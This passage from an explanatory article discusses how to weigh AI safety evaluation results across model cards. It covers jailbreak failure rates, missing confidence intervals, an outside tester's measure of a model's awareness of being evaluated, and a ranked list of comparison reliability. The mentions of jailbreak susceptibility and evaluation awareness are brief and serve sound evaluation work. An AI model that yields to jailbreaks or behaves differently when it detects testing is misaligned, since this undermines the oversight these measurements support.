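1 − (1 − 0.085)^(200/15) = 69%

If the same few scenarios always failed and the others never did, the rate would still be 8.5%. Astra's rate could therefore be far below Opus 4.6's or above it, even before accounting for the different attacks and tasks.

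Missing details make it hard to check such comparisons. OpenAI's tables of results on challenging prompts omit the number of prompts and confidence intervals, and several other results appear only as charts. In September, OpenAI did add 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks. Outside testers also lack some information. Apollo, for example, compared Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's rather than Sol's because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

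Public conversations could provide a common test, but nobody has yet established how well they predict failures in models from companies other than OpenAI. Williams and colleagues checked forecasts from WildChat, a public set of conversations, only against real use of ChatGPT. Its conversations came from users of older OpenAI models, so they may predict OpenAI's failure rates better than other companies'. The researchers encourage other developers to run the same check on their own products.

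### How far to trust a comparison

The most reliable comparisons keep everything the same except the model. In order from the strongest to the weakest:

1. A tester runs both models on the same prompts at the same time, with the same settings and grader, and didn't choose the prompts because one of the models had failed on them. Both the direction and the approximate size of a change are credible if the confidence interval excludes zero change. OpenAI's replays of Sol and Astra on the same coding tasks come closest to this.
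2. A tester does the same with prompts designed to be difficult or based on older models' failures. A large change probably has the right direction, but its size doesn't apply to ordinary use.
3. A developer publishes both scores in one table, but may have measured them at different times. Readers should compare the older model's scores with those in the previous card. If some columns have changed and others match exactly, this is no better than comparing two cards.
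4. The scores come from different cards by the same developer. Re-measurement alone changed one of the scores above 16-fold, so even a large difference is weak evidence unless another test confirms it. A halving time calculated from such scores means very little.
5. The scores come from different developers' own tests. They can't show which company's model fails less often. For that, an outside tester has to run both models under the same conditions, as FAR.AI did with its jailbreaks.
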